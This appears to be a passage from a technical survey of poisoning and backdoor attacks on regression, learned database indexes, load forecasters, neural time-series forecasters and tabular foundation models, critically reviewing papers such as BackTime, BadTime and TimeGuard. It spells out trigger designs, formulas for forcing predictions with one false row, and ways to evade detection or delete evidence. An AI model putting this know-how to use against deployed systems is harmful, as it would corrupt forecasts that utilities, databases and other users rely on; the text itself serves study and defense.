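Even 0.4 may be too high, because for small changes the coefficients should shift roughly in proportion to the budget. The first 0.25 of budget apparently brought the models 0.41 closer to the nearest targets, but the next 0.25 brought them only another 0.03 closer. Extending the trend back to a budget of zero suggests that the models started about 0.91 from these targets instead of 1.294. If so, the smallest budget moved them by only about 0.03.

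The more distant targets raise the same doubt. A target at 1.399 is 0.105 farther away than one at 1.294 in the same direction, so an attack that gets within 0.89 of the nearer one is automatically within about 0.99 of the farther one. The table implies an average of 1.07. Alfeld and colleagues were surprised by how fast the loss rose with distance, and suspected some unknown property of the problem rather than a failure of the search. But the best attacks could not produce this pattern. Either the search did worse on distant targets, or the starting distances were not the ones stated. The loss with no attack would show which, but they do not report it. (They also count 45,000 attacks, which fits three budgets, whereas the table has four.)

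The method looks sound, since it follows from the chain rule. The experiment is weak evidence about how much damage a small budget can do, particularly because it used no real data and included no comparison with random changes of the same size.

### Keys inserted into a learned index

Adding one row to a learned database index can change the responses of thousands of other rows. A database uses an index to find the record with a given key, such as a customer number. A learned index keeps the records in key order and uses a model to predict each key's rank (its position in that order). The database then searches around the predicted position, so a larger error makes the search longer.

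The key is the feature and the rank is the response, so each inserted key raises the responses of all larger keys by one. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) were the first to study poisoning of these indexes, in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*. They point out that the attacker can choose a key but not its rank, which depends on the other keys. In an example with ten keys, an attack that ignored this would add the key 40 with rank 1, although 40 would be the largest key and so have rank 11.

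Their attack on a single linear model inserts a key into a gap between existing keys. They noticed that the error is always highest when the new key is at one end of the gap, so the attacker only has to try keys next to existing ones. To insert several keys, the attacker repeats the search, adding the most harmful key each time.

In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui prove that this finds the best single key. They also show that the repeated search can miss the best set. One of their examples has the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39:

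| Inserted keys | MSE of the refitted line |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| 12 (best single key) | 0.30 |
| 12, then 10 (repeated search) | 0.56 |
| 37 and 38 (best pair) | 0.60 |

Inserting 12 changes the ranks of five of the seven honest keys and more than doubles the MSE.

The repeated search is usually close to the best attack. Sato and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the MSE that any attack can cause, by assuming an attacker who can duplicate existing keys and choose keys after seeing the slope of the line. In tests with 1,000 legitimate keys, the bound was on average 3% above the MSE from the repeated search, and never more than 25% above it. A defender could use the same calculation to find how many new keys the model can accept before its MSE might exceed a chosen limit.

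Kornaropoulos and colleagues report that their attack raised the MSE of a single linear model by a factor of up to 100 when the keys were evenly distributed. They also attacked a two-stage index, in which a first model sends each key to one of many small linear models. The error of the whole index rose by a factor of up to 300, and that of individual linear models by up to 3,000, although the abstract gives 3,000 for both. On a real list of 5,300 salaries from Miami-Dade County, the error of the index rose by a factor of 4 to 24.

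The factors are huge partly because the clean error is tiny. Evenly distributed keys lie almost exactly on a line, so even a modest error after poisoning is many times larger. For normally distributed keys, which a line fits badly even before poisoning, the factor was at most 8.

The effect on speed is also much smaller than the effect on the MSE. Sato and colleagues measured lookups with a single linear model and found them up to 1.6 times slower when the attacker added 20 keys for every 100 legitimate ones, a poisoning rate of about 17%. Adding random keys barely slowed them. The search in these tests doubles its range at each step, so it needs only three or four more steps to cover an error ten times as large.

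The poison is difficult to remove because the inserted keys sit among honest ones in crowded parts of the range. Kornaropoulos and colleagues argue that TRIM would discard many honest keys too, and would have to recalculate the ranks whenever it dropped a key. They did not test this. A more basic problem is that an inserted key's rank is correct, so there is no false response to find. The database also has to keep the key in case a user looks it up, and the key still shifts the other keys' ranks even if the defender leaves it out of training.

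Researchers have since studied attacks on more elaborate indexes. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) covers attacks on ALEX, an index that can accept new keys while in use. An earlier evaluation had found ALEX fairly insensitive to some kinds of poisoning, but it used mainly small and synthetic datasets. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026) presents an attack that inserts keys before the database builds the index. This attack reduced performance more than earlier attacks that exploited how ALEX handles new keys.

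### Falsified records of electricity demand

Power companies forecast demand, or load, from years of records. If an attacker raises the recorded loads, the company may pay for power and equipment it doesn't need. If the attacker lowers them, the company may have too little capacity, which increases the risk of blackouts.

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied past loads by random factors and compared how well four types of model forecast the following year's loads. Support vector regression, which ignores small residuals and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, was the most robust. Linear regression was close behind, and a method based on fuzzy logic was the least robust. All four gave poor forecasts when the attack was large.

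A follow-up gives a clearer picture of why. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, trained models on two years of hourly loads and forecast the next year. They changed a random share of the training loads by random percentages, with an average increase of 50% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The table gives the average forecast error as a percentage of the true load:

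| Share of loads changed | Linear regression | Least absolute errors | Support vector regression | New weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 27.4 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 42.0 | 39.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 |

Raising 40% of the loads by an average of 50% raises the overall average by 20%, and the linear regression forecasts rise by about the same proportion.

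Minimizing absolute errors works well at 40% because the false loads have no unusual leverage. The 289 variables in this model describe the date, hour and temperature, not past loads. A false load therefore changes only one response, unlike a false value in an autoregressive model.

The new method first fits a model by least absolute errors, then gives less weight to hours whose residuals are unusual in size and fits a second model. It still works when 60% of the loads are false, probably because the random percentages scatter the false loads while the true loads remain consistent with each other. It fails when the false loads are more consistent too. With 70% of the loads changed, cutting the standard deviation of the percentages from 50 to 25 points raised its error from 9.6% to 28%, while that of linear regression stayed at about 32%. Luo and colleagues point out that a wider spread also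 means that more of the changes are decreases, which partly cancel the increases.

Random changes are therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could do. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) instead derived a closed-form attack on a linear load forecaster. Research on defenses has continued to use simpler attacks. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), for example, tests another robust regression method on load histories in which a random share of the values is too high.

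Forecasting models that use past loads as features could be harder to protect. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes a model whose training rows contain the load, weather and time for each of several previous periods, although the attack in that paper comes after training. If such a model used the previous 24 hours, one false load could enter 25 training rows, once as the target and 24 times as a feature. A large false value would then have leverage, and minimizing absolute errors might no longer protect the fit.

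## Hidden triggers in neural forecasters

A backdoored forecasting model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, so its users are less likely to notice the poisoning than if it distorted every forecast. Before training, the attacker plants examples in which the trigger, a short pattern, comes just before a false outcome. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to its recent readings. A model trained on clean data would treat the same pattern as a minor fluctuation. Test-time evasion also alters the input, but the attacker has not tampered with training and has to exploit whatever the model happened to learn.

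Linear autoregressive models are poorly suited to backdoors because their forecasts change only in proportion to changes in the inputs, whereas a neural network's forecast can change abruptly when a trigger appears.

A hidden trigger makes a classifier output the wrong class. A forecaster outputs a series of numbers, so the attacker instead picks a shape for the forecast to follow, such as a false surge in traffic. Researchers measure how well the attack works by the distance between the forecast and the chosen shape.

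### BackTime

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu et al., 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on models that forecast many related series at once. The attacker can read and edit the training data but does not run the training or know which model the victim will use. The attack is data poisoning in the strict sense, followed by a change to the input when the model makes a forecast.

One of the datasets, PEMS03, contains traffic readings from 358 highway sensors in California at five-minute intervals. The model reads the last 12 values from every sensor and forecasts the next 12, which is one hour. At each chosen time $t$, the attacker overwrites 11 values in a row on the chosen sensors:

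$$\tilde x_{t-4},\dots,\tilde x_{t-1} = x_{t-5}+g_1,\ \dots,\ x_{t-5}+g_4,$$

$$\tilde x_{t},\dots,\tilde x_{t+6} = x_{t-5}+p_1,\ \dots,\ x_{t-5}+p_7.$$

The first four values are the trigger $g$ and the next seven are the target pattern $p$, both added to the last unaltered reading. The trigger may deviate from that reading by up to 0.2 standard deviations of the data, and the pattern by up to 0.4. If the last unaltered reading is 100 and the standard deviation is 50, the trigger stays between 90 and 110 and the pattern between 80 and 120. The injected values can differ from the readings they overwrite by much more than these limits if traffic was changing quickly.

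The attacker can target any variables, and Lin and colleagues used 30% of them. To decide which timestamps to poison, they sorted those in PEMS03 into ten groups by how badly a clean model forecast them, then poisoned each group separately with a simple trigger. The backdoor worked best in the groups with the highest errors, probably because the model can learn little from the clean data there. BackTime therefore poisons the 3% of timestamps with the highest errors.

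That 3% includes only the starting points. The attack changes 11 steps for each one, so it can alter up to a third of the time steps on the target variables, or about 10% of all the values. Because training windows overlap, the same altered values appear in more than one window. If the starting points were evenly spaced, almost every 24-step window (12 input steps and 12 output steps) would contain some altered values.

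The trigger is different each time. BackTime generates it as follows:

1. Keep only the slow movements of each target variable, and use them to estimate which variables move together.
2. Feed the six values before the trigger into a small neural network, which shares information between related variables and proposes a trigger for each.
3. Squash the proposed values so that they stay within the limit.

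Training this generator is another bilevel problem, which Lin and colleagues solve approximately with a stand-in forecaster. They update the stand-in on the poisoned data, then update the generator to bring the stand-in's forecasts closer to the pattern, and repeat. A penalty makes the trigger values nearly cancel out, so the trigger fluctuates like ordinary noise. The generator uses only past values, so an attacker could run it on live data.

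Some windows contain only part of the poison, so the generator is trained only on windows whose input contains the whole trigger. Each window is weighted by the fraction of the pattern that falls in its output. With these lengths, each starting point gives seven useful windows, with weights of 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 1/7.

Lin and colleagues report two mean absolute errors (MAEs). One compares forecasts from clean inputs with the true outcome. The other compares forecasts from triggered inputs with the attacker's pattern, so a low value means a successful attack. The table averages over three neural forecasters, TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer, with a pattern that rises and then returns to its starting level:

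| Dataset | Clean error, clean model | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from pattern, clean model | Distance from pattern, fixed random trigger | Distance from pattern, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
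| ETTm1 (electricity transformers) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the backdoored models' forecasts match the false pattern about as closely as they match real traffic. The attack also works on models other than FEDformer, the stand-in model. The clean model's distance from the pattern was measured on clean inputs, so it does not show how a clean model would react to the trigger.

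A fixed random trigger achieves much of the effect on most of the datasets, so the generator is responsible for only part of it. Lin and colleagues write that BackTime outperformed every other attack on PEMS04 for all three models, but in their full results for FEDformer, the random trigger brought the forecasts within 16.67 of the pattern, while BackTime brought them only within 25.92. The weather results are also odd, because poisoning reduced the error on clean data by a third. The clean models may have trained badly, which would make it hard to judge how much poisoning harms accuracy on clean data.

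Two general anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding the altered times. Their AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Delaying the effect

BackTime's pattern starts immediately after the trigger, at the same time for every variable. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose a separate delay for each variable. In its example, an attacker falsifies traffic readings at 6 p.m. to produce a false forecast for the main highway an hour later, with different delays for the side roads.

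As in BackTime, the attacker only supplies data, and poisons 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables. The main change is that the trigger encodes the delay. For each variable, the generator receives a bell curve centered on the step where the pattern should start, so a delay of two steps produces a different trigger from a delay of five. The victim's model learns to tell these triggers apart. The generator's training gives less weight to longer delays and penalizes errors in the parts of the forecast that should stay accurate.

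Liu and colleagues built two versions. One adapts BackTime's generator, and the other runs a forecaster backward, from the falsified future to a trigger that could have preceded it. As described, the backward version also uses the true values around the pattern, which an attacker working in real time would not have.

They tested both on the same three forecasters. The table gives the average distance from the attacker's pattern, including results for a simple attack that uses real readings as its trigger, taken from just before a stretch of data that resembles the pattern:

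| Dataset | Copied readings | BackTime | Delayed, adapted generator | Delayed, backward version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| PEMS03 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 17.21 | 19.72 |
| PEMS04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.85 | 27.40 |
| PEMS08 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.52 | 17.79 |
| ETTh1 (electricity transformers) | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

BackTime was bound to struggle in this comparison because Liu and colleagues trained it with one delay at a time, then tested it with random delays that differed between variables. The results show that the new attack handles such delays better, but not that it is stronger when the attacker needs no delay. Encoding the delay does seem to matter. When they removed the bell curve from the adapted generator, the distance from the pattern for Autoformer rose from 16.9 to 30.6.

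The rest of the forecast stays almost as accurate as usual. On PEMS03, the adapted generator's error outside the pattern is 18.46, compared with 18.32 on clean inputs. The backward version reduces accuracy more on the weather data, where its clean error is 15.63, compared with 10.69 for BackTime.

The delays in the tests were much shorter than in the traffic example. A seven-step pattern has to fit inside a 12-step forecast, so it can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes for the traffic data.

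### Backdoors in long forecasts

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends backdoors to forecasts of up to 720 steps, but assumes a more powerful attacker. The victim sends its data and model design to an outside training service that the attacker controls. The attacker can change the training procedure as well as the data, so the attack goes beyond data poisoning in the strict sense. The attacker can't change the model design, which the victim can inspect. After training, the attacker writes the trigger into a few input variables, for example by tampering with a power company's smart meters.

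Long forecasts make a backdoor harder to plant because the false pattern is a tiny part of what the model learns. By default, BadTime poisons 10% of the training windows, targets 10% of the variables and falsifies 52 of the 96 output steps. This makes only about 0.5% of the output values false, or 0.05% if the attacker poisons 1% of the windows. Ordinary training gives each value the same weight, so the false ones can have little effect on the model. BadTime instead averages the error on the pattern separately and gives it its own weight, however rare the pattern is. An attacker who only supplies data cannot change the training objective in this way.

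The other changes concern the poisoned examples and the trigger:

- **Windows.** About 30% of the poisoned windows have true outcomes that already resemble the pattern, and the rest have outcomes as different from it as possible. With only one kind, the model might learn to associate the pattern with other features of those windows instead of the trigger.
- **Variables.** BadTime estimates which variables most influence the target and splits the trigger among them, so no single variable carries a long disturbance.
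- **Timing.** Each piece goes where its variable best predicts the target. If temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, the false temperatures go several hours before the pattern.
- **Starting values.** The first trigger comes from real readings that preceded an outcome similar to the pattern. BadTime then improves the trigger and the model in turn.

Xiang and colleagues report that BadTime's forecasts were on average 57% closer to the pattern than BackTime's, while the error on clean data changed by less than 1%. The attack still worked with 1% of the training data poisoned. Removing any one of the design features increased the distance from the pattern by 31% to 89%, with the largest increase when the variables were chosen at random.

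Among the defenses they tested, only further training on half of the original training data removed the backdoor almost completely. A victim of this attack could do that, because it still has the data it sent to the service, but it would have to do much of the training it had paid the service to do.

### Why defenses for classifiers do badly

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 defenses made for classifiers and tested them on forecasters. Most barely helped, for several reasons.

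Many of these defenses accept or reject whole training examples. In PEMS03, one example is a window covering 358 sensors. If the attacker poisons 30% of them, about 250 are still clean, and they dominate any score for the whole window. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger have a similar problem, because they search across all the variables at once.

Other defenses identify poisoned examples by their low loss early in training, because classifiers learn them unusually quickly. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few epochs (passes through the training data). A forecaster can fit many smooth series closely, whether clean or poisoned, and overlapping windows make the two even harder to distinguish. Some defenses also compare examples within each class. Forecasting data has no classes, so the team had to create substitute groups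 by clustering to test these defenses.

Defenses that use trusted clean data did better. Against BackTime on PEMS03, further training on a clean 5% of the windows increased the distance from the pattern from 14.2 to 18.2, and PDB, the best earlier method, increased it to 22.4. PDB plants the defender's own harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, and the version tested assumed that the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger.

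Checking inputs for triggers at prediction time hardly worked. The best of the three methods had an average AUC of about 0.55, and all three took between 4 and 100 times as long as ordinary forecasting.

### How TimeGuard selects its training data

TimeGuard makes a separate decision for each variable in each window. If a window has poison on 100 sensors, the model can still learn from the others. Write $m_{t,c}=1$ if the defender trusts variable $c$ in the window at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The model then minimizes the average loss $\ell_{t,c}$ over the trusted parts:

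$$\frac{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\,\ell_{t,c}}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}.$$

TimeGuard needs no clean data to start with. It chooses the first trusted parts using two tests and keeps only those that pass both:

1. **Reconstruct the past from the future.** The attacker designs the trigger to predict the pattern, but the pattern need not predict the trigger. TimeGuard briefly trains a second model to work backward, and for each variable keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest error.
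2. **Look for near-copies.** Poisoned windows share a pattern, so they tend to resemble one another, especially around the point where the input ends and the forecast begins. TimeGuard measures how closely each window correlates with its nearest neighbors and keeps the 20% that are most distinctive.

If the two tests were independent, only about 4% of the windows would pass both. After ten epochs of training on this small set, TimeGuard gradually expands it to half of the windows for each variable. It first selects distinctive windows, then takes those with the lowest loss among them. Without the distinctiveness requirement, poisoned windows that are easy to learn could return to the set.

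Nguyen and colleagues support the second test with a theorem. They treat the forecaster as a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data, in which inputs that resemble the current one count for more. The distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target is then at most

$$\frac{N_{\text{bg}}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_{\text{p}}\,e^{-\gamma\sigma_p^2}} + L\,\sigma_p.$$

Here $N_{\text{p}}$ and $N_{\text{bg}}$ are the numbers of poisoned and other windows, and $\sigma_p$ measures how far the poisoned inputs lie from the triggered one. $M$ is the largest gap between the other windows' outcomes and the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the greatest weight any of those windows receives. $\gamma$ sets how fast the weights fall with distance, and $L$ limits how fast the target changes with the input. The bound gets smaller as the poisoned inputs move closer together, so clustering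 helps the attacker. Because this is only an upper bound, a more scattered attack might still succeed.

They therefore also evaluated an attacker who knows about the defense and tries to get past both of its tests. This attack was slightly weaker than the original BackTime against an undefended model. TimeGuard still reduced its effect, but by less than it reduced BackTime's.

### What TimeGuard achieves

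The main tests used the forecasters FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM. For a defense, a greater distance from the attacker's pattern counts as better. These are the averages on PEMS03:

| Attack | No defense | PDB | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random trigger | 17.8 | 54.7 | 104.7 |
| BackTime | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| BackTime adapted to the defense | 15.3 | – | 30.6 |
| BadTime | 20.9 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

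TimeGuard depends on selecting variables separately. When it selected whole windows instead, its result against BackTime fell from 39.3 to 14.9, about the same as with no defense.

For the BadTime result, Nguyen and colleagues put BadTime's finished trigger into the training data and then trained the model with TimeGuard. Xiang and colleagues designed BadTime for an attacker who runs the training service. Such an attacker would leave TimeGuard out, so the result does not cover that situation.

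The very large distances raise another doubt, because a forecast can be far from both the attacker's pattern and the truth. With a fixed random trigger, TimeGuard's FEDformer forecasts were about 100 away from the pattern, compared with about 40 for Lin and colleagues' clean FEDformer. If the two tests are comparable, the defended forecasts must have missed the true values by at least 45 on average, compared with a normal error of about 16. The attacker would have lost control of the forecast's shape but could still ruin the forecast. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a bad model would also have a high error on clean inputs, but that check misses a model that goes wrong only when the trigger appears. Measuring the error against the true outcome on triggered inputs would settle the question, but neither of their two error measures does this.

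TimeGuard's effect on clean-data error also varies. The error rose by less than 5% on PEMS03. On the transformer data, ETTm1, it rose by 14% under BackTime, and the distance from the pattern was hardly better than with PDB (1.44 compared with 1.42).

TimeGuard worked across different amounts of poison. With up to 4% of timestamps and 40% of variables poisoned on PEMS03, all three models' forecasts stayed more than 35 away from BackTime's pattern. The protection was weaker when BackTime poisoned every variable. TimeGuard increased the average distance from 13.0 to 25.3, while PDB increased it to 20.6, but SimpleTM's forecasts were still within 13.9 of the pattern with TimeGuard.

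Longer forecasts weakened BackTime even without a defense. At 48 steps, the undefended models' forecasts were more than 30 away from the pattern, which supports Xiang and colleagues' view that a short trigger loses its influence over long forecasts.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested AutoTimes, a method that turns pretrained language models into forecasters. The results for BackTime on PEMS03 were similar at all three sizes:

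| Language model | Distance from pattern, no defense | Distance from pattern, TimeGuard | Clean error, no defense | Clean error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.2 | 32.0 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 6.2 | 33.9 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.0 | 32.8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |

Without a defense, these models followed the false pattern more closely than any of the three main forecasters did, so pretraining on text gave no protection. TimeGuard increased the largest model's training time by 43%, from about 13.6 hours to 19.5. In these tests, the poison was in the data used to adapt a language model to forecasting. Forecasters such as TimesFM are pretrained on much larger collections of time series. If those were poisoned, a company using the model would not be able to apply TimeGuard, which works during training, because it would not control the pretraining.

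## Models that read labeled rows at prediction time

Tabular foundation models are networks that can make predictions from a table without training on it. The user supplies a set of labeled rows, called the context, and a new row, called the query. In one pass, the model predicts the query's label, which is a number in regression and a class in classification. This is called in-context prediction. Developers pretrain these models, mostly on synthetic tables, and the parameters do not change afterward.

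An altered context row resembles poison in its content, because the model relies on it as an ordinary model relies on training data. In its timing it resembles evasion, because the row is part of the input to a fixed network and takes effect at the next prediction. The attacker's optimization problem is also closer to evasion. Write $\phi$ for the fixed parameters, $D$ for the honest context rows and $(x_q, y_q)$ for the query and its true label. In regression, the attacker solves

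$$\max_{D_p}\ \bigl(y_q - f(x_q,\ D\cup D_p;\ \phi)\bigr)^2.$$

These models have no inner training problem to solve, so an attacker who has the parameters can backpropagate directly through the network. The attacks in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) change the query and leave the context unchanged, which is ordinary evasion.

### One altered row can force any prediction

The clearest result for regression concerns a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models and most tabular foundation models. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, study a single-layer version without the usual nonlinear step. After training on many linear regression tasks, it predicts

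$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q,$$

where $M$ is the number of context rows and $W$ is a matrix fixed by the training. This amounts to starting with all coefficients at zero, taking one gradient step on the context rows and applying the result to the query.

Suppose an attacker replaces one row with $(x_a, y_a)$ and wants the prediction to be $t$. If $s$ is the sum over the other rows, the prediction becomes $(s + y_a\,x_a^\top W x_q)/M$, so the attacker needs

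$$y_a = \frac{Mt - s}{x_a^\top W x_q}.$$

This has a solution for any target unless the denominator is zero, which has probability zero for random features. The attacker can instead keep any nonzero response and solve for the features by pointing $x_a$ in the direction of $W x_q$. The false row can therefore have ordinary features or an ordinary response, but usually not both.

A small example shows how this differs from least squares. Take one feature, $W=1$ and four context rows: two with a feature of 1 and a response of 0.5, and two with a feature of −1 and a response of −0.5. The query has a feature of 2, so the correct prediction is 1. The attacker wants 10 and may alter one row:

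| Altered row | Prediction of the linear transformer | Prediction of OLS, no constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Response of 0.5 changed to 18.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Feature of 1 changed to 37 | 10 | 0.03 |

The false response works on both methods, but the false feature works only on the transformer. OLS divides by the sum of squared features, so a huge feature shrinks the coefficient. No single value of that feature could raise the OLS prediction above about 1.08.

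The theorem puts no limit on the false values. With 40 rows of the same kind instead of four, the attacker would need a response of 180.5, so a check on the range of responses gives more protection as the context grows. The false row also distorts other predictions. In the example, the model predicts 20 instead of 2 for a query of 4.

### Larger transformers

Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on linear regression tasks with 20 features and 40 context rows, and attacked them by using gradients to search for false values. In eight-layer models, changing the features of one row brought the prediction very close to the attacker's target. Changing only responses generally took several rows, whereas one false response is enough for the linear transformer.

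A longer context helped if the attacker could alter a fixed number of rows, but not if they could alter a fixed share of them. Adding layers made no consistent difference. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports that deeper transformers needed more misleading examples before their output changed, but it studies classification, with an attacker who adds examples instead of optimizing their values.

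Further training on attacked contexts made the models much more resistant. Models trained against three altered rows resisted attacks on seven, and including attacked contexts from the start of training worked little better than adding them at the end. Training against false features barely reduced accuracy on clean data, while training against false responses reduced it moderately.

Anwar and colleagues also found that attacks built for one large transformer often failed on another with the same design and training procedure but a different random seed. The formula for the linear transformer raised the larger models' errors without producing the target value. Keeping a model's parameters secret might therefore offer some protection against targeted attacks, but anyone can download the parameters of a public tabular model.

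In the linear transformer formula above, each label's weight depends only on the features and the query. But Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested five public tabular models on regression and found that changing one context label changes the weight of the others. Such a model might give little weight to one isolated false price but more to several that agree with each other.

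The study did not test attacks, but it describes a step that could help an attacker. The software for these models subtracts the average context label, divides by the standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the network's output. Suppose 99 honest responses are close to 0 and one false response is $V$. The average is then $V/100$ and the standard deviation is about $V/10$, so if the network's output is $g$, the final prediction is about

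$$\frac{V}{100} + \frac{V}{10}\,g.$$

To predict a value near 0, the network has to output almost exactly −0.1. An error of 0.01 in that output shifts the prediction by $V/1000$, which the attacker can make arbitrarily large by raising $V$. Unless the software also limits extreme labels, the operator should check the labels' range first.

### Copies of the query with the wrong label

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests a much simpler attack on two current tabular models, TabICL and TabPFN. The study covers binary classification, not regression. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, but knows the query's features in advance, perhaps because they submitted it, and can write to the table that supplies the context. They overwrite one to five random context rows with exact copies of the query that carry the wrong label.

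The tests used 30 public datasets with numerical features and contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows, so one false copy was at most 0.23% of the context. Alparslan attacked about 1,300 queries per model, all of which the model had classified correctly beforehand. For comparison, Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same altered rows. The table gives the average share of correct predictions that one false copy reversed:

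| Model | Training on the altered rows? | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | No | 53% |
| TabPFN | No | 65% |
| Random forest | Yes | 98.7% |
| CatBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | Yes | 52% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 1.8% |

Three false copies reversed 94% of predictions for TabICL and 97% for TabPFN. As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copies with the true label. These reversed the prediction for only one query across all the models and datasets, so the wrong label caused the damage, not the presence of a copy. A single true copy corrected about 80% of the predictions that the two tabular models had got wrong.

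The results for the conventional models are consistent with how those models work. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time. Most trees are therefore trained on the false copy, and if they keep splitting until they fit their samples perfectly, as they do by default in common software, they give the query the wrong label. Logistic regression uses the same few coefficients for every row, and one row among hundreds or thousands barely changes them.

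TabPFN's prediction is a weighted vote over the context labels, so Alparslan could see how much weight each row received. When one false copy reversed a prediction, it received only 31% of the weight on average. But the unpoisoned rows of the wrong class also gained weight, from 11% to 45%, which gave that class a majority. This matches the finding in regression that one label can change the influence of others.

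One false copy reversed every prediction on some datasets and none on others. A real duplicate of the query with its true label also protected the prediction. None of the 17 queries that had such a duplicate changed class after a single false copy.

The attack hardly affected other queries, on which the models' AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average and by no more than about 0.010 on any dataset. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an attacker with no particular target query flipped the labels of the most central context rows, which reduced overall accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. A false row evidently does most of its harm near its own position in the table.

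The percentages do not apply to regression, which has no class boundary to cross. If a regression model also took a weighted average of labels and gave a false copy 31% of the weight, a house price overstated by \$100,000 would raise the prediction by \$31,000, with the other weights unchanged. Real models may behave differently, since Biloš and colleagues found a simple rule that reproduces TabICL's classifications but none that reproduces its regression predictions.

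### Deleting the evidence

The evidence an attack leaves depends on how the operator builds the context. If the operator builds it once and reuses it, the attacker must insert the false row before then, and the row remains available for inspection. If the model reads a live table, the attacker can add the row just before the prediction and delete it just after. The model's parameters keep no trace of the row, and a later audit of the table won't find it. To investigate a suspicious prediction, the operator needs a saved copy of the context that produced it.

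However, this form of the attack is easy to catch at prediction time. The false row has the same features as the query, so the operator only has to search the context for rows whose features match the query's. Alparslan reports that this check found every false copy and flagged about 2% of queries when there was no attack. The check has to run before each prediction, since any query might be the target.

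An attacker could evade an exact-match check by changing a floor area from 120 to 120.1 square meters. The operator would then have to look for near-duplicates, which are more common in honest data and would cause more false alarms. Alparslan deliberately chose the most conspicuous form of the attack and did not test near-copies, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well the check would work against a more careful attacker.

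### Forecasters that read a series' history

Similarly, pretrained time-series forecasters read the history of a series they were never trained on and continue it. Someone who falsifies that history changes only the input, as in the 2016 attack on a fixed autoregressive model. But a pretrained forecaster can also infer from a long history how the series behaves.

Researchers have tested these models with falsified histories. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them on eight datasets, using histories of 128 readings. The table shows the range of increases in forecast error across the datasets:

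| Forecaster | Attacker uses the model's gradients | Attacker can only query the model |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1,459% to 4,879% | 96% to 399% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 52% to 250% |
| TimeMoE | 4% to 81% | 37% to 160% |
| Chronos | – | 5% to 111% |
| Moirai | 31% to 163% | 6% to 72% |
| UniTS | 6% to 146% | −1% to 23% |

TimeMoE's error rose more under the weaker attacker on every dataset, so its low figures in the gradient column probably reflect a failed gradient search rather than a robust model.

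The team calls the changes to the history minimal, which is doubtful. The figures are averages over attacks that altered between a quarter and all of the readings. The printed limit on each change is 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the history, but variance is in squared units, so for a series with a standard deviation of 50, even the lowest limit would allow changes of up to 625. The team may have scaled the data first or meant the standard deviation, but a change of one standard deviation at every step would still be large.

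TabPFN-TS is the closest link to the attacks on tables. It turns each past reading into a labeled row, with the reading as the label and features derived from its time, and gives these rows to TabPFN. An attacker who falsifies past readings therefore falsifies context labels in a regression problem. The increases of 52% to 250% show that a tabular model can be vulnerable in regression too, though only to an attacker who changes many labels at once.

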